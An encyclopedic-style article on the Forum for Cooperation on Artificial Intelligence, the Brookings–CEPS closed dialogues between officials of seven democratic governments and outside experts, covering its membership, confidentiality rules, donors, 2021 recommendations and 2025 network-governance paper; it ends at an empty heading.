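# The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence: dialogues between officials of democratic governments and outside experts

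## Who takes part and under what rules

The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a series of closed discussions of AI policy between government officials and outside experts. It is run by two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. The officials come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the experts come from companies, universities and civil society. Each dialogue covers one or two topics, often related to regulation, technical standards or joint research. FCAI does not make rules or negotiate agreements. The organisers publish reports and summaries, which governments are not obliged to use.

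### Founders and members

Cameron Kerry and Joshua Meltzer of Brookings and Andrea Renda of CEPS founded the forum, according to Forum Europe, a conference organiser. Kerry is a former acting US secretary of commerce, Meltzer is a former Australian diplomat and trade negotiator, and Renda is a specialist in regulation. Brookings says Kerry and Renda still lead the forum, now with Elham Tabassi, who is also at Brookings.

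Accounts of the founding date differ. The forum's progress report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), gives 2019, while Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies* gives early 2020. Both dates may be right. The two institutes became partners in 2019, according to CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report* (2021), and may have set up the forum itself some months later. The dialogues started in June 2020.

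The project was transatlantic at first, with Canada, the EU, the UK and the US taking part. Australia, Japan and Singapore had joined by October 2021. Kerry and colleagues justify the choice of these seven by saying that they all lead in AI policy and investment and share trade ties, security interests and democratic values. In 2021 the seven produced almost half of world GDP and, Kerry and colleagues estimate, had most of the world's AI research, talent and commerce.

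These criteria explain why China is absent. Kerry and colleagues cite the use of AI by "techno-authoritarian regimes" such as China's as one reason for likeminded countries to work together. But the criteria don't fully determine membership, since South Korea seems to meet them and is not a member. Some dialogues have examined the AI strategies of African and Latin American countries, whose governments do not belong to the forum either.

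The organisers held nine dialogues in the first 16 months, then slowed to four a year from 2023 to 2025. The session of March 31, 2026 is number 29 on Brookings' official list, and two more followed in April and July.

### Track 1.5 in all but name

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks among people outside government, who may know officials well but speak for themselves. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part alongside outside experts. These officials attend in an unofficial capacity, according to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a study of how to run such meetings.

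Brookings and CEPS call FCAI "multistakeholder" or "high-level" and do not appear to use the label "Track 1.5". The label is still a fair description of the format. It is slightly loose because the organisers do not publish whether officials speak personally or for their governments, and because the track vocabulary comes from conflict resolution, where participants belong to hostile groups or nations. The FCAI governments are on friendly terms.

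Brookings also runs a dialogue that is clearly track 2. Since October 2019, its foreign policy programme and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and national security (Brookings 2025). Those talks involve former officials and scholars from rival countries, while FCAI brings serving officials of friendly governments together with companies and civil society and deals mostly with civilian policy.

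Kerry and colleagues say only that the two think tanks convened the forum because they saw a need for deeper work on international cooperation. People who have run unofficial talks give more practical reasons for having think tanks, rather than governments, convene them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies and need outsiders to do that work. He added that companies and civil society are usually not invited to intergovernmental meetings, which is awkward for a technology built mostly by the private sector. Governments also keep "total deniability" because they can pick up an idea from unofficial talks or walk away from it.

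That last argument is weaker for FCAI than for the talks Edelman had in mind. A government can easily disown what a retired official said in Geneva, but it is harder to disown a serving official, which is part of why FCAI's confidentiality rules matter so much.

### How a session runs

Before each dialogue, the organisers send participants a briefing guide, which can be anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand words long. The guide for the March 2026 session, in Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* (2026), reviewed experiments on AI and productivity, compared adoption rates across countries and discussed why small firms lag behind. It also included a reading list and fourteen discussion questions. One was when governments should buy AI systems, when they should buy services and when they should build shared components themselves.

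Prepared contributions come next. In April 2026, the team that wrote a draft report briefly presented its tools for mapping AI rules, as described in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026). The July 2026 dialogue had two panels instead, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Participants then discuss the topic, and afterwards Brookings publishes the guide with a summary that doesn't name the speakers.

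Only recent sessions have left a record of all these steps. The November 2025 session has a guide with questions but no full summary, and *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) covers the discussion in only two sentences. The official list has a short paragraph on each dialogue from October 2022 onwards, which shows that presentations and discussion were already part of the format. In October 2023, for example, participants ranked the areas where they thought international cooperation was necessary, and there was a presentation on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. For the earliest dialogues, Kerry and colleagues mention group discussions and "numerous interviews with individual participants", so the progress report drew on interviews as well as the meetings.

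The guides that Brookings publishes also differ slightly from the ones participants read. The organisers say they updated the November 2025 guide in April 2026. The March 2026 reading list includes a report dated April 13, two weeks after the session, and the July 2026 guide mentions EU rules that took effect on August 2, ten days after that session. The changes look harmless, but because of them the published guides cannot show exactly what the officials read.

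### The Chatham House Rule

FCAI dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it or which organisation the speaker belongs to.

In the April 2026 summary, for example, "one government official" describes a generally hands-off approach, with regulation only for specific harms and a policy review about every six months. The next paragraph uses Singapore as an example of this approach. Readers may infer that the official was from Singapore, but they cannot confirm it.

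Officials have more reason than most people to want this protection. If they express doubts about a pending law on the record, the press can report them, or another government can later cite them as a concession. Under the rule, officials can admit that a policy is not working or try out an idea that no minister has approved. Guest and colleagues recommend the rule because it helps people speak freely. They add that a good proposal may spread further if nobody knows who made it, since opponents can't discredit it by attacking its source.

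But their recommendation applies only to meetings of mostly technical experts from the US, China and elsewhere, with no official representatives present. Guest and colleagues warn that confidentiality can reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways", and think it may do more harm than good in other settings, such as meetings between governments. FCAI falls between the two cases. It cannot bind anyone, which makes secrecy less worrying, but officials who write AI policy meet there with companies that will have to follow it.

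Outsiders mainly lose context. When the organisers write that participants "broadly agreed", outsiders cannot tell whether all seven governments agreed, or whether most of the voices came from industry and academia. An argument against a new reporting duty carries different weight depending on whether a regulator or a regulated company made it. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials' private positions differed from their public ones, or whether the summary reflects the discussion fairly.

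### Who was in the room

Attendance is equally hard to establish. Brookings writes that the first nine dialogues brought together "hundreds of participants". That implies an average of at least twenty or so per session, although the total may count regular participants several times. The official list omits participants' names, attendance figures for individual dialogues, and whether people met online or in person. The first sessions were probably online because they took place in 2020, during the pandemic, but this is a guess.

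Speakers at the public launch of the progress report in October 2021 included Lynne Parker of the White House, Elissa Strome of the Canadian research institute CIFAR, Jon Whittle of Data61 in Australia, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter (Brookings, 2021). They show the kind of person the forum works with, though they may not have attended the closed sessions.

Guest and colleagues are undecided on whether organisers should keep attendance secret. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending and prevents one controversial participant from harming the others' reputations. But participants get no public credit for their work, and the event may look less credible. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing some of the names as a compromise.

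Other organisers disclose more. In 2025 Canada and South Korea held an AI dialogue that its hosts openly call track 1.5 in the title *Canada-Republic of Korea Track 1.5 Dialogue*. The agenda from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada names speakers, including a cyber attaché at a Canadian embassy, and lists only the final roundtable as closed-door. Organisers can therefore include officials and still publish a programme, at least for part of the day.

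### Do such dialogues work?

The evidence is thin. Guest and colleagues looked at three precedents: the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons; the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering; and a recent series of workshops on AI ethics. They also drew on handbooks on track 2 diplomacy and their own experience. They did not search for cases systematically, and the handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict. They had the impression that even less research exists on track 1.5, the format closest to FCAI's. Their conclusions are therefore informed judgements by analogy rather than measurements of effects.

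They expect two main benefits: participants may understand the risks of AI better and make better decisions at home, and the talks may help bring about formal cooperation, as networks of experts seem to have done in nuclear arms control. AI policy offers some support for this too. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that track 2 talks have produced consensus statements and informed later official negotiations. Unlike those statements, FCAI's progress report presents its views as entirely its authors' own, and no official or company endorsed its recommendations by attending.

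Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worry that participants might pass on technical knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or might reveal how capable their own country's systems are when their government wants to keep that secret. They expect many of their points to apply to track 1.5 dialogues as well. These risks seem fairly low for FCAI, because its members are not each other's main rivals and much of its agenda consists of comparing national regulation and discussing international institutions, both of which Guest and Williams recommend as low-risk topics.

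Legitimacy is probably the more serious problem for a forum of this kind. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, believed that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate because the conference could not then be seen as secretive. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans saw as biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues cite this case to support their advice to use non-partisan funders, by which they mainly mean funders without strong ties to a political party or a markedly hawkish or dovish stance towards the other participating countries.

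### Donors

Brookings and CEPS both take money from technology companies. In 2021, Kerry and colleagues disclosed that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce were among the donors to Brookings, and that Facebook, Google and Microsoft were donor members of CEPS. The US State Department was also a Brookings donor, so one of the FCAI governments was helping to fund one of the hosts. In the July 2026 commentary, Tanner and colleagues disclosed that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were "general, unrestricted donors" to Brookings.

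A reader might worry because the donor companies build and sell the systems whose regulation the forum discusses. Donors could interfere directly with a report, but they could also subtly influence which topics organisers pick, which experts they invite or which policies they come to regard as realistic. The Chatham House Rule makes this influence harder to judge, since a summary will not reveal that an argument came from a donor's employee.

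The institutions reply that no donation influences their findings, and Brookings adds that each publication represents only the views of its authors. The donations are described as "unrestricted", which gives this some support, because a company that contributes to a general budget has less influence over a particular project than one that pays for it directly. The published record shows no sign that a donor changed a conclusion. Still, outsiders have to take the institutions' assurance on trust, and the disclosures do not give the size of the donations or identify who pays for the dialogues.

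## The first dialogues and the 2021 recommendations

The October 2021 progress report contains 15 recommendations. It draws on the first eight dialogues, held over twelve months, and on the organisers' interviews and research. A ninth dialogue took place before the public launch on October 27, according to the Brookings transcript *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values* (2021).

Kerry and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary and say that they would consult participants on them afterwards. The report includes little of the discussion. One dialogue covered definitions of AI and two covered risk. Many of the policymakers and experts said they were unsure what other countries were trying to achieve, and one unnamed participant complained that people in international discussions talk a lot about cooperation but need to show some. Elsewhere Kerry and colleagues mostly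 attribute ideas to the dialogues and their own work together, so readers can't tell which ideas came from the dialogues.

### The case for cooperation

The argument starts with AI research, which needs data, computing power and skilled people, all of which are cheaper to pool than to duplicate. International teams wrote 27.8 percent of AI papers as of 2019. Training an advanced model could then cost over a million dollars, which is small by today's standards. Kerry and colleagues cite the physics laboratory CERN, whose computing grid links 170 centres in 42 countries, as a model for sharing such costs.

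The next concern is that divergent rules may force a company to build a different model, or collect its data differently, for each market. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but small ones often can't. Kerry and colleagues imagine a product that combines a language model built in Canada, a video algorithm trained in Japan and network analysis from France, which is only practical if the rules in those places are compatible. They cite a 2018 OECD estimate that regulatory divergence costs the financial industry about $780 billion a year. That figure shows divergence can be expensive, but it is weak evidence about AI, since finance has had detailed national rules for decades and AI had almost none in 2021.

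Kerry and colleagues also appealed to shared democratic principles. All seven governments had adopted ethical principles for AI, which overlapped heavily on matters like fairness and privacy but less on human oversight and environmental sustainability. They wanted the seven to turn these principles into compatible rules, partly to offer an alternative to China's model.

Kerry and colleagues thought governments could align AI rules more easily than older ones because there was not yet as much law to undo. In data protection, by contrast, the EU and the US had developed very different privacy laws, and needed special frameworks in 2000 and again in 2016 so that companies could move personal data across the Atlantic. Even so, Kerry and colleagues did not want identical AI rules everywhere, because they thought countries could learn from each other's differences.

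### The fifteen recommendations

Kerry and colleagues name three areas for cooperation: regulation, standards and joint research. R1 to R10 deal with regulation and data, R11 to R14 with standards, and R15 with research. (At the launch, Renda counted data as a fourth area.)

| No. | Recommendation | Authors' timescale |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Consider international cooperation when drafting national AI policy | Fairly short |
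| R2 | Refine a common approach to responsible AI | Short |
| R3 | Agree on a common, technology-neutral definition of AI | Fairly short |
| R4 | Agree on the outlines of risk-based regulation | Short for general agreement, longer for risk categories |
| R5 | Agree on uses of AI to prohibit | Gradual, and dependent on R2 and R4 |
| R6 | Cooperate within sectors such as health, transport and finance | Fairly short |
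| R7 | Share the results of regulatory experiments | Short |
| R8 | Exchange experience of using AI in government | Short to begin |
| R9 | Cooperate on accountability, including audits | None given |
| R10 | Assess how data rules and AI research affect each other | None given |
| R11 | Develop international standards step by step | None given |
| R12 | Coordinate on standards and encourage Chinese participation | None given |
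| R13 | Extend trade rules on standards from goods to services | None given |
| R14 | Fund wider participation in standards bodies | None given |
| R15 | Set criteria and governance for large joint research projects | Near term |

The 2021 report is supposed to give a timescale for each recommendation, but it gives none for R9 to R14. The numbering is also slightly inconsistent. A table of future topics contains a second R12, on information-sharing networks, and the text of R10 refers to an R17. An earlier draft probably had more recommendations.

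### A common definition (R3)

A legal definition of AI determines which products a law covers. If two governments define AI differently, an agreement between them on risk or testing will apply to different products in each place.

The seven governments' definitions of AI varied a lot. Canada's directive on automated decisions covered technology that does tasks which would ordinarily need "biological brainpower". Japan's contract guidelines used the term to mean machine learning and related software. A US statute listed five alternative definitions, including any system designed to think or act like a human. Kerry and colleagues thought only the EU and US wordings looked suitable for regulation.

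They wanted a broad definition that didn't depend on particular techniques. A narrow definition lets regulators concentrate on the methods that worry them most, such as machine learning, but it goes out of date, and companies can avoid it by mixing techniques. Their model was an OECD expert group's description of AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. They thought the matter was urgent because the EU's draft AI Act was already going through the legislature.

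The OECD revised its definition of AI in 2023, and the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 uses nearly the same words. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The EU also dropped the list of techniques from its 2021 draft, so the final definition is closer to what R3 recommended.

Although this agrees with FCAI, it is not evidence of the forum's influence. Kerry and colleagues themselves noted in 2021 that the EU's draft was already largely in line with the OECD's wording, which the EU could follow without the forum's help.

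### Risk and prohibitions (R4 and R5)

Risk-based regulation sets strict rules for dangerous uses of AI and few or none for harmless ones. R4 looked easy because most FCAI governments already endorsed this idea, but they disagreed about what it meant in practice.

The EU's draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to low, and focused on safety and fundamental rights. Under US guidance, federal agencies were to compare expected harms with expected benefits and did not have to mitigate every foreseeable risk. In the two dialogues on risk, participants discussed whether regulators should compare an AI system with the status quo, and whether they should count the harm of not using it. A regulator who counts only a diagnostic system's errors, for example, could reject it even if it is safer than the clinic's current methods.

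Governments that accept the principle can still classify risks differently, as they do for medical devices. The US has three risk classes, while Japan and the EU have four each, and Japan's scheme differs slightly from the EU's. Kerry and colleagues therefore suggested a shared table of how each country classifies each application, which developers could use even if the categories never converged.

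R5 concerns the top of the scale, the uses of AI that governments should ban outright. Kerry and colleagues call these "redlines" and proposed a short initial list that the seven would extend as agreement grew. Their example was generalised social scoring by governments, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The list would also be a collective answer to China's use of AI.

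Social scoring was probably the easiest case, because a democratic government gives up little by renouncing it. The EU's draft proposed banning some manipulative systems, but this was a harder case because, as Kerry and colleagues pointed out, many consumer apps manipulate people to some extent and don't deserve a ban. The draft also restricted remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition. This technology worried European data protection authorities and several American states and cities.

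The final AI Act bans social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, and it includes several prohibitions that the draft lacked. But the EU had proposed the core of that list before the progress report came out, and R5 concerned a list that all seven governments would share, which one member's law does not provide.

### A shared record of experiments (R7)

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules suspended. In 2019 the US consumer finance regulator began offering up to two years' relief from some requirements. Data protection authorities in the UK, Norway and France opened sandboxes for AI that uses personal data.

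Sandboxes are expensive to run, and in 2021 regulators had no agreed international guidance on how to design them. Kerry and colleagues proposed a joint platform where governments would record what they had tried and learned. The platform is one of the report's more practical ideas because it works even if the participants never agree on how to regulate AI.

They also hoped that a developer might eventually go through the sandbox in one country and then enter the others' markets. This is much harder, because a regulator would have to trust another government's test, which presumably requires the agreement on risk that R4 was meant to produce.

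### China and the standards bodies (R12)

Technical standards matter more once governments start to regulate. Under the EU's draft law, a company that followed the relevant standards would be presumed to comply. Whoever writes the standards therefore has some influence over what the law requires in practice.

All seven FCAI governments favour industry-led standards bodies. The state has a much larger role in China, and security officials in other countries feared that Beijing would use these bodies to serve its strategic aims. Companies that attended the meetings were less worried. Kerry and colleagues report that some Chinese participants had made useful contributions, and that proposals which favoured China but lacked technical credibility had made no progress in ISO, IEC or IEEE. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC. IEEE admits individual experts, and Chinese participation there had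 grown, but its emphasis on expertise seemed to limit the influence of any one country.

The paper acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. It does not count Chinese proposals or compare their success with that of other countries' proposals, so the reassuring view depends largely on the impressions of people who were there.

Their compromise was to encourage Chinese participation while agreeing on "costs", which could include trade measures, for anyone who strategically used a standards body to slow or stall its work. They warned FCAI governments not to copy China by taking control, since that would turn technical meetings into another arena for geopolitical rivalry. If the process stalled, large companies might set standards by default, or the world might split into Chinese and Western standards.

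I think the encouragement is easier to defend than the penalties. Delegates often object to a draft standard for good technical reasons, and someone would have to decide when an objection was a delaying tactic. If governments decide, they become more involved in bodies that the 2021 report says industry should lead. R14 avoids this problem because it would pay for more academics and small companies to attend, and for meetings in more countries.

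### The public launch

Nadine Dorries, then the UK's digital secretary, opened the launch event. She called the report "excellent" and a "helpful step", but did not commit the UK to any of the recommendations. Five panellists then responded. Renda introduced them as regular and very active participants in the dialogues, so their remarks are a rare public record of what participants thought. The audience was friendly, and IBM and the British and Australian governments all had speakers at the event and were also Brookings donors.

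Jon Whittle, of Australia's national science agency, was nervous about any focus on AI, because a company could avoid regulation by arguing that its product wasn't really AI. A broad definition of AI, as R3 recommends, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Whittle preferred to build human values into software in general, and he thought the report neglected education and the practical tools that engineers need to apply standards.

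Lynne Parker of the White House welcomed cooperation and wanted to harmonise some approaches, but described a growing international consensus for regulating AI by sector and use. The EU was then drafting a single law for all sectors. Elissa Strome, who ran Canada's national AI strategy at CIFAR, was most enthusiastic about R15 and added that joint research could not succeed with a "Western-centric viewpoint".

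The company representatives talked mostly about practice. Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter said many documents called for AI audits, but she had not seen a standard account of what an audit is, a gap R9 was meant to address. Francesca Rossi of IBM recalled that the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had intense discussions about the definition of AI and whether to have red lines at all. She thought these discussions improved the result. None of the five discussed R12, according to the Brookings transcript.

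### From R15 to a working paper

R15 is the recommendation whose next steps are easiest to follow. Kerry and colleagues thought that governments would struggle to settle their differences in the abstract, and that a joint project would give them a reason to do so. They proposed six criteria:

- The project addresses a problem that matters globally and that no country can solve alone.
- It is large enough for pooled money, data and computing power to make a real difference.
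- Its results are a public good, available to poorer countries as well.
- It forces the participants to work through regulatory and ethical questions in a concrete case.
- They can measure its progress.
- Governments start it, but companies, universities and civil society share in running it.

Their models were CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station. The comparison is imperfect because particle physicists did not have to reconcile national laws on medical records. Kerry and colleagues also conceded that these projects had flourished in the 1990s, when countries were more cooperative.

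On February 10, 2022, participants in a dialogue considered four candidates: climate change, public health, privacy-enhancing technologies, and better measurement of the economy. Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground*, a working paper published later that year, recommended two of them: privacy-enhancing technologies and the use of AI to monitor and manage climate change.

These technologies let people analyse data without seeing all of it. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains a model on its own patients' records and shares only what the model has learned. This could ease some of the disputes behind R10, because the records need not cross a border. The progress report had already mentioned both climate projects and federated learning as possibilities, so it is unclear how much difference the dialogue made.

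Governments did start joint work in both areas. The UK and the US ran a joint prize competition for privacy-enhancing technologies, but they had announced it in December 2021, two months before the dialogue. In January 2023 the EU and the US agreed to cooperate on AI research in five fields, including extreme weather and climate forecasting, but they could have reached this agreement without FCAI, through their own Trade and Technology Council. Both efforts were also bilateral and smaller than the CERN-like project that R15 described. Two years after the dialogue, CEPS (2024) was still urging the EU and the US to invest jointly in privacy-enhancing technologies.

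### Taking stock in late 2022

The dialogue of October 18, 2022 returned to regulation, specifically conformity assessment, which means checking that a product meets legal requirements. The EU's 2021 draft required an outside body to check remote biometric identification and AI inside certain products that already needed such checks. Providers of other high-risk systems could check their own. According to Brookings, participants also discussed Canada's AI bill and the US AI Bill of Rights. Its short entry on the dialogue does not include any conclusions.

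On December 7, participants discussed the 15 recommendations and reviewed progress on them. The public entry does not list which recommendations had advanced or who had acted on them, though those details would be the best evidence of what the governments had done with the report.

The progress report also listed seven topics for later dialogues. One was standards, which had a session in June 2023. Two others were China and a possible AI trade agreement, but neither is the main subject of any dialogue that Brookings describes from October 2022 onwards. The organisers may have covered them in the year before October 2022, when they held four other dialogues that the official list omits.

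## The dialogues on global AI institutions and the 2025 paper

In 2023 the dialogues shifted from aligning national rules, the main subject of the 2021 recommendations, to dividing responsibilities among international bodies. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024) cites a Council of Europe count of about 450 AI governance initiatives. Some people wanted a new global body to coordinate them. The organisers preferred a loose network of existing bodies, and Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued for this at length in *Network architecture for global AI policy*.

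### Nine dialogues in two years

| Dialogue | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | March 10, 2023 | The UN's Global Digital Compact |
| 18 | May 2, 2023 | Generative AI |
| 19 | June 27, 2023 | Technical standards |
| 20 | October 17, 2023 | Areas and forums for cooperation |
| 21 | February 7, 2024 | AI strategies in Africa |
| 22 | May 9, 2024 | Global AI institutions; AI safety institutes |
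| 23 | October 2, 2024 | The GPAI merger, the Hiroshima AI Process and the UN |
| 24 | November 15, 2024 | The network of AI safety institutes |
| 25 | February 25, 2025 | AI policy in Latin America |

The Global Digital Compact is a UN agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was a group of governments and experts that merged in 2024 into the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

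Brookings dates dialogue 24 to November 2025, which must be a mistake. The entry is listed between those for October 2024 and February 2025, and the dialogue was about the safety institutes' network ahead of its first meeting, which took place in San Francisco in November 2024.

At a session in October 2023, participants produced a ranking and discussed "which initiatives, if any" looked most promising. Brookings has not published the ranking, which would be the closest thing to a vote the forum has had.

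### The "recipe for global governance"

In May 2024 the organisers gave a presentation on a "recipe for global governance". They mapped the existing institutions and compared two options: a network that builds on those institutions step by step, and a new international body to coordinate the work. Brookings does not describe how participants responded.

The organisers had stated their preference ten weeks earlier. In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) called for a "distributed and iterative" approach and rejected a single governing body as a goal for the foreseeable future. Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director for science and technology, wrote both that paper and the 2025 paper. The basic idea is older. In *Remarks by Cameron Kerry, former US Acting Secretary of Commerce*, a speech about the international order in general, Kerry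 (2022) called for a network with many nodes that would provide "diversity, redundancy, and resiliency", three qualities that the 2025 paper also lists.

So the core of the argument predates all nine of these dialogues. Participants may still have supplied examples or objections, and earlier sessions may have influenced Kerry before he gave the speech, but outsiders cannot tell. The four authors mention the dialogues only in passing, as "roundtables" that they had convened for almost five years, and don't attribute any argument to a participant. They do thank FCAI's project manager, so the paper came out of the forum's work. The organisers say in Brookings' *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* that many ideas from the dialogues appear in FCAI reports and blogs, but they don't say which ones.

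It is just as hard to separate the organisers' views from those of governments. Two weeks before the recipe session, the journalist Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* on a confidential paper in which the US questioned the need for new UN institutions on AI. American officials may have made this case in the dialogues, the organisers may have persuaded them of it, or the two may have reached the same view independently, since it was fairly common by then. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had observed in March that the search for a single institutional solution had faded and that many people expected overlapping institutions instead.

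### Why advanced AI needs varied responses

Kerry and colleagues begin the 2025 paper by describing how little anyone knows about advanced models. Developers cannot fully explain how their models work, and the quality of the code their language models wrote surprised them. Models can also change after release, when other companies train them further on their own data. Governments therefore have to keep revising their rules. They need a steady supply of information from developers, users and outside researchers, and they have to act on it quickly.

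The problems also require different groups of countries. Any broad agreement on military AI has to start with the US and China, because it would achieve little without them. Bringing AI to poorer countries involves development banks, aid agencies and companies as well as many governments. Like-minded allies can cooperate more closely on security than a body that includes their rivals. This is the most convincing step in the argument, because it shows why no single list of members would suit every task and doesn't depend on an analogy.

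### The internet analogy

The internet has no central governing body. Data moves between many hubs and takes another route if one fails. Kerry and colleagues think AI governance can work in a similar way, with ideas travelling through whichever forum is quickest. They also cite Metcalfe's law, which relates the effect of a network to the square of the number of its connection points. Ten organisations can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so information might spread much faster in the larger group, though each pair that talks also uses staff time.

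Their main institutional example is ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages internet domain names. A US agency originally appointed its board. The US later ended this connection, and the board became accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet". Kerry worked on the change, first as an official and then at a law firm that advised on it. He and his co-authors see ICANN as proof that companies, engineers and users can run something technical for a long time with little government involvement. They concede that AI raises far more questions of public policy than domain names do, that the internet has magnified harmful information, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to it later.

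Another weakness of the analogy is that international bodies are not interchangeable. Data can take any route across the internet because all the networks use the same protocols. But the OECD can't enforce an EU law if the European Commission fails to do so, and a standards committee can't inspect a laboratory. The internet also needs a central body for tasks that duplication would disrupt, so ICANN coordinates domain names to stop two websites from sharing an address.

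### From the G7 to the OECD

Kerry and colleagues cite the G7 as evidence that a network can produce results. In 2016 Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers. The OECD took on the work and in 2019 adopted principles for AI, which 44 countries came to support and the G20 used for its own declaration.

Something similar happened after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in the G7, while the US and the EU agreed to develop a code of conduct and the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers. The G7 drew on this work for the principles and code of conduct it adopted in late 2023. Another 49 governments then joined a "Friends Group" in support, and the OECD developed a way for companies to report on how they apply the code.

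That is fast by diplomatic standards. But the code is voluntary, and the number of governments endorsing it is weak evidence of whether any company has changed its behaviour.

GPAI is a more awkward example, whose history Wyckoff tells in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Canada and France designed it around centres in Montreal and Paris, so the other members felt they had little control. It also lacked a stable budget. Its experts expected to recommend policy, but the US and some large European countries insisted that it should only help implement policy. Wyckoff concludes that new bodies are harder to build than politicians expect, and that a new body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. He would rather the UN used an existing organisation.

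He knows this history well from his years at the OECD, but those years also mean he is not a neutral judge of whether the OECD was the right home for GPAI. The merger supports his case against new institutions. It gives less support to the case for overlap, because governments chose to combine the two overlapping bodies.

### Overlap as insurance

Kerry and colleagues accept that some forums will duplicate each other's work. They regard this as a series of natural experiments, in which some efforts do better than expected and others fail. A failure in one place doesn't stop the rest, whereas in a centralised system, bureaucracy or a quarrel between the United States and China could hold up everything.

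Overlap gives this protection only if the forums fail independently, but the same few governments lead many of them. A change of policy in Washington can weaken the G7, the OECD and the safety institutes' network together. The day after the paper came out, the US and the UK declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Yet the OECD's work on company reporting continued, which is the kind of resilience the paper described.

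### An agency with inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. Their proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, would give an international authority power over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, restrict their release and require audits. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also called for such a body.

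Kerry and colleagues replied in 2024 that setting up bodies like the IAEA took decades and required treaties. This is only partly right, because the IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, though its inspection system took much longer to develop. In the 2025 paper they add that nuclear energy was never a general-purpose technology, and that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for central control.

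These replies work better against a regulator for all AI than against the agency OpenAI proposed. Altman and his colleagues wanted to exempt models below the threshold from licences and audits, so the range of AI's uses is a weak objection to their proposal. None of the forums in the paper's network can inspect a company without its consent or block a release. If a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, governments cannot safely rely on learning from failed experiments.

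The political objection is stronger. Inspectors would need the consent of both the US and China, and Kerry and colleagues see limited scope for deep cooperation between the two. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), also found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation, and thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers. It added that this might change if the risks became more acute. Kerry and colleagues are less clear about the future. They call consolidation "premature", which suggests it may be appropriate later, but they also expect networks to remain the only form of cooperation that can keep up with AI.

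### Gaps and duplication

The UN advisory body thought the existing arrangements were full of gaps, but it did not propose a regulator. It warned that poor coordination could split the world into incompatible systems of rules. Standards bodies, for example, lacked agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "transparency". The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for comparing standards, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to act as the "glue" between them.

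Kerry had read a leaked draft and objected that the advisory body hadn't identified any work on managing AI's risks or aligning national policies that others weren't already doing. He agreed that international cooperation was needed but denied that it had to mean global governance. He was particularly wary of a UN exchange that would evaluate standards as well as collect them, and wanted any UN AI office to be a facilitator, not a policymaker.

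It was reasonable to ask for specific gaps, though OpenAI had named one the year before, the lack of compulsory international inspections of advanced AI. On the rest, the two sides are closer than Kerry's tone suggests. The advisory body also described its approach as networked, and the disagreement is mostly about how much the UN should coordinate. Wyckoff admits that a network requires coordination and may cause "some incoherence". This is hardest on small governments, because a ministry with two AI specialists can't follow the OECD, UNESCO and several standards bodies at once.

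In the continuing argument over global AI institutions, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposes a single roadmap anchored in the UN. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in 2026.

### The 118 countries

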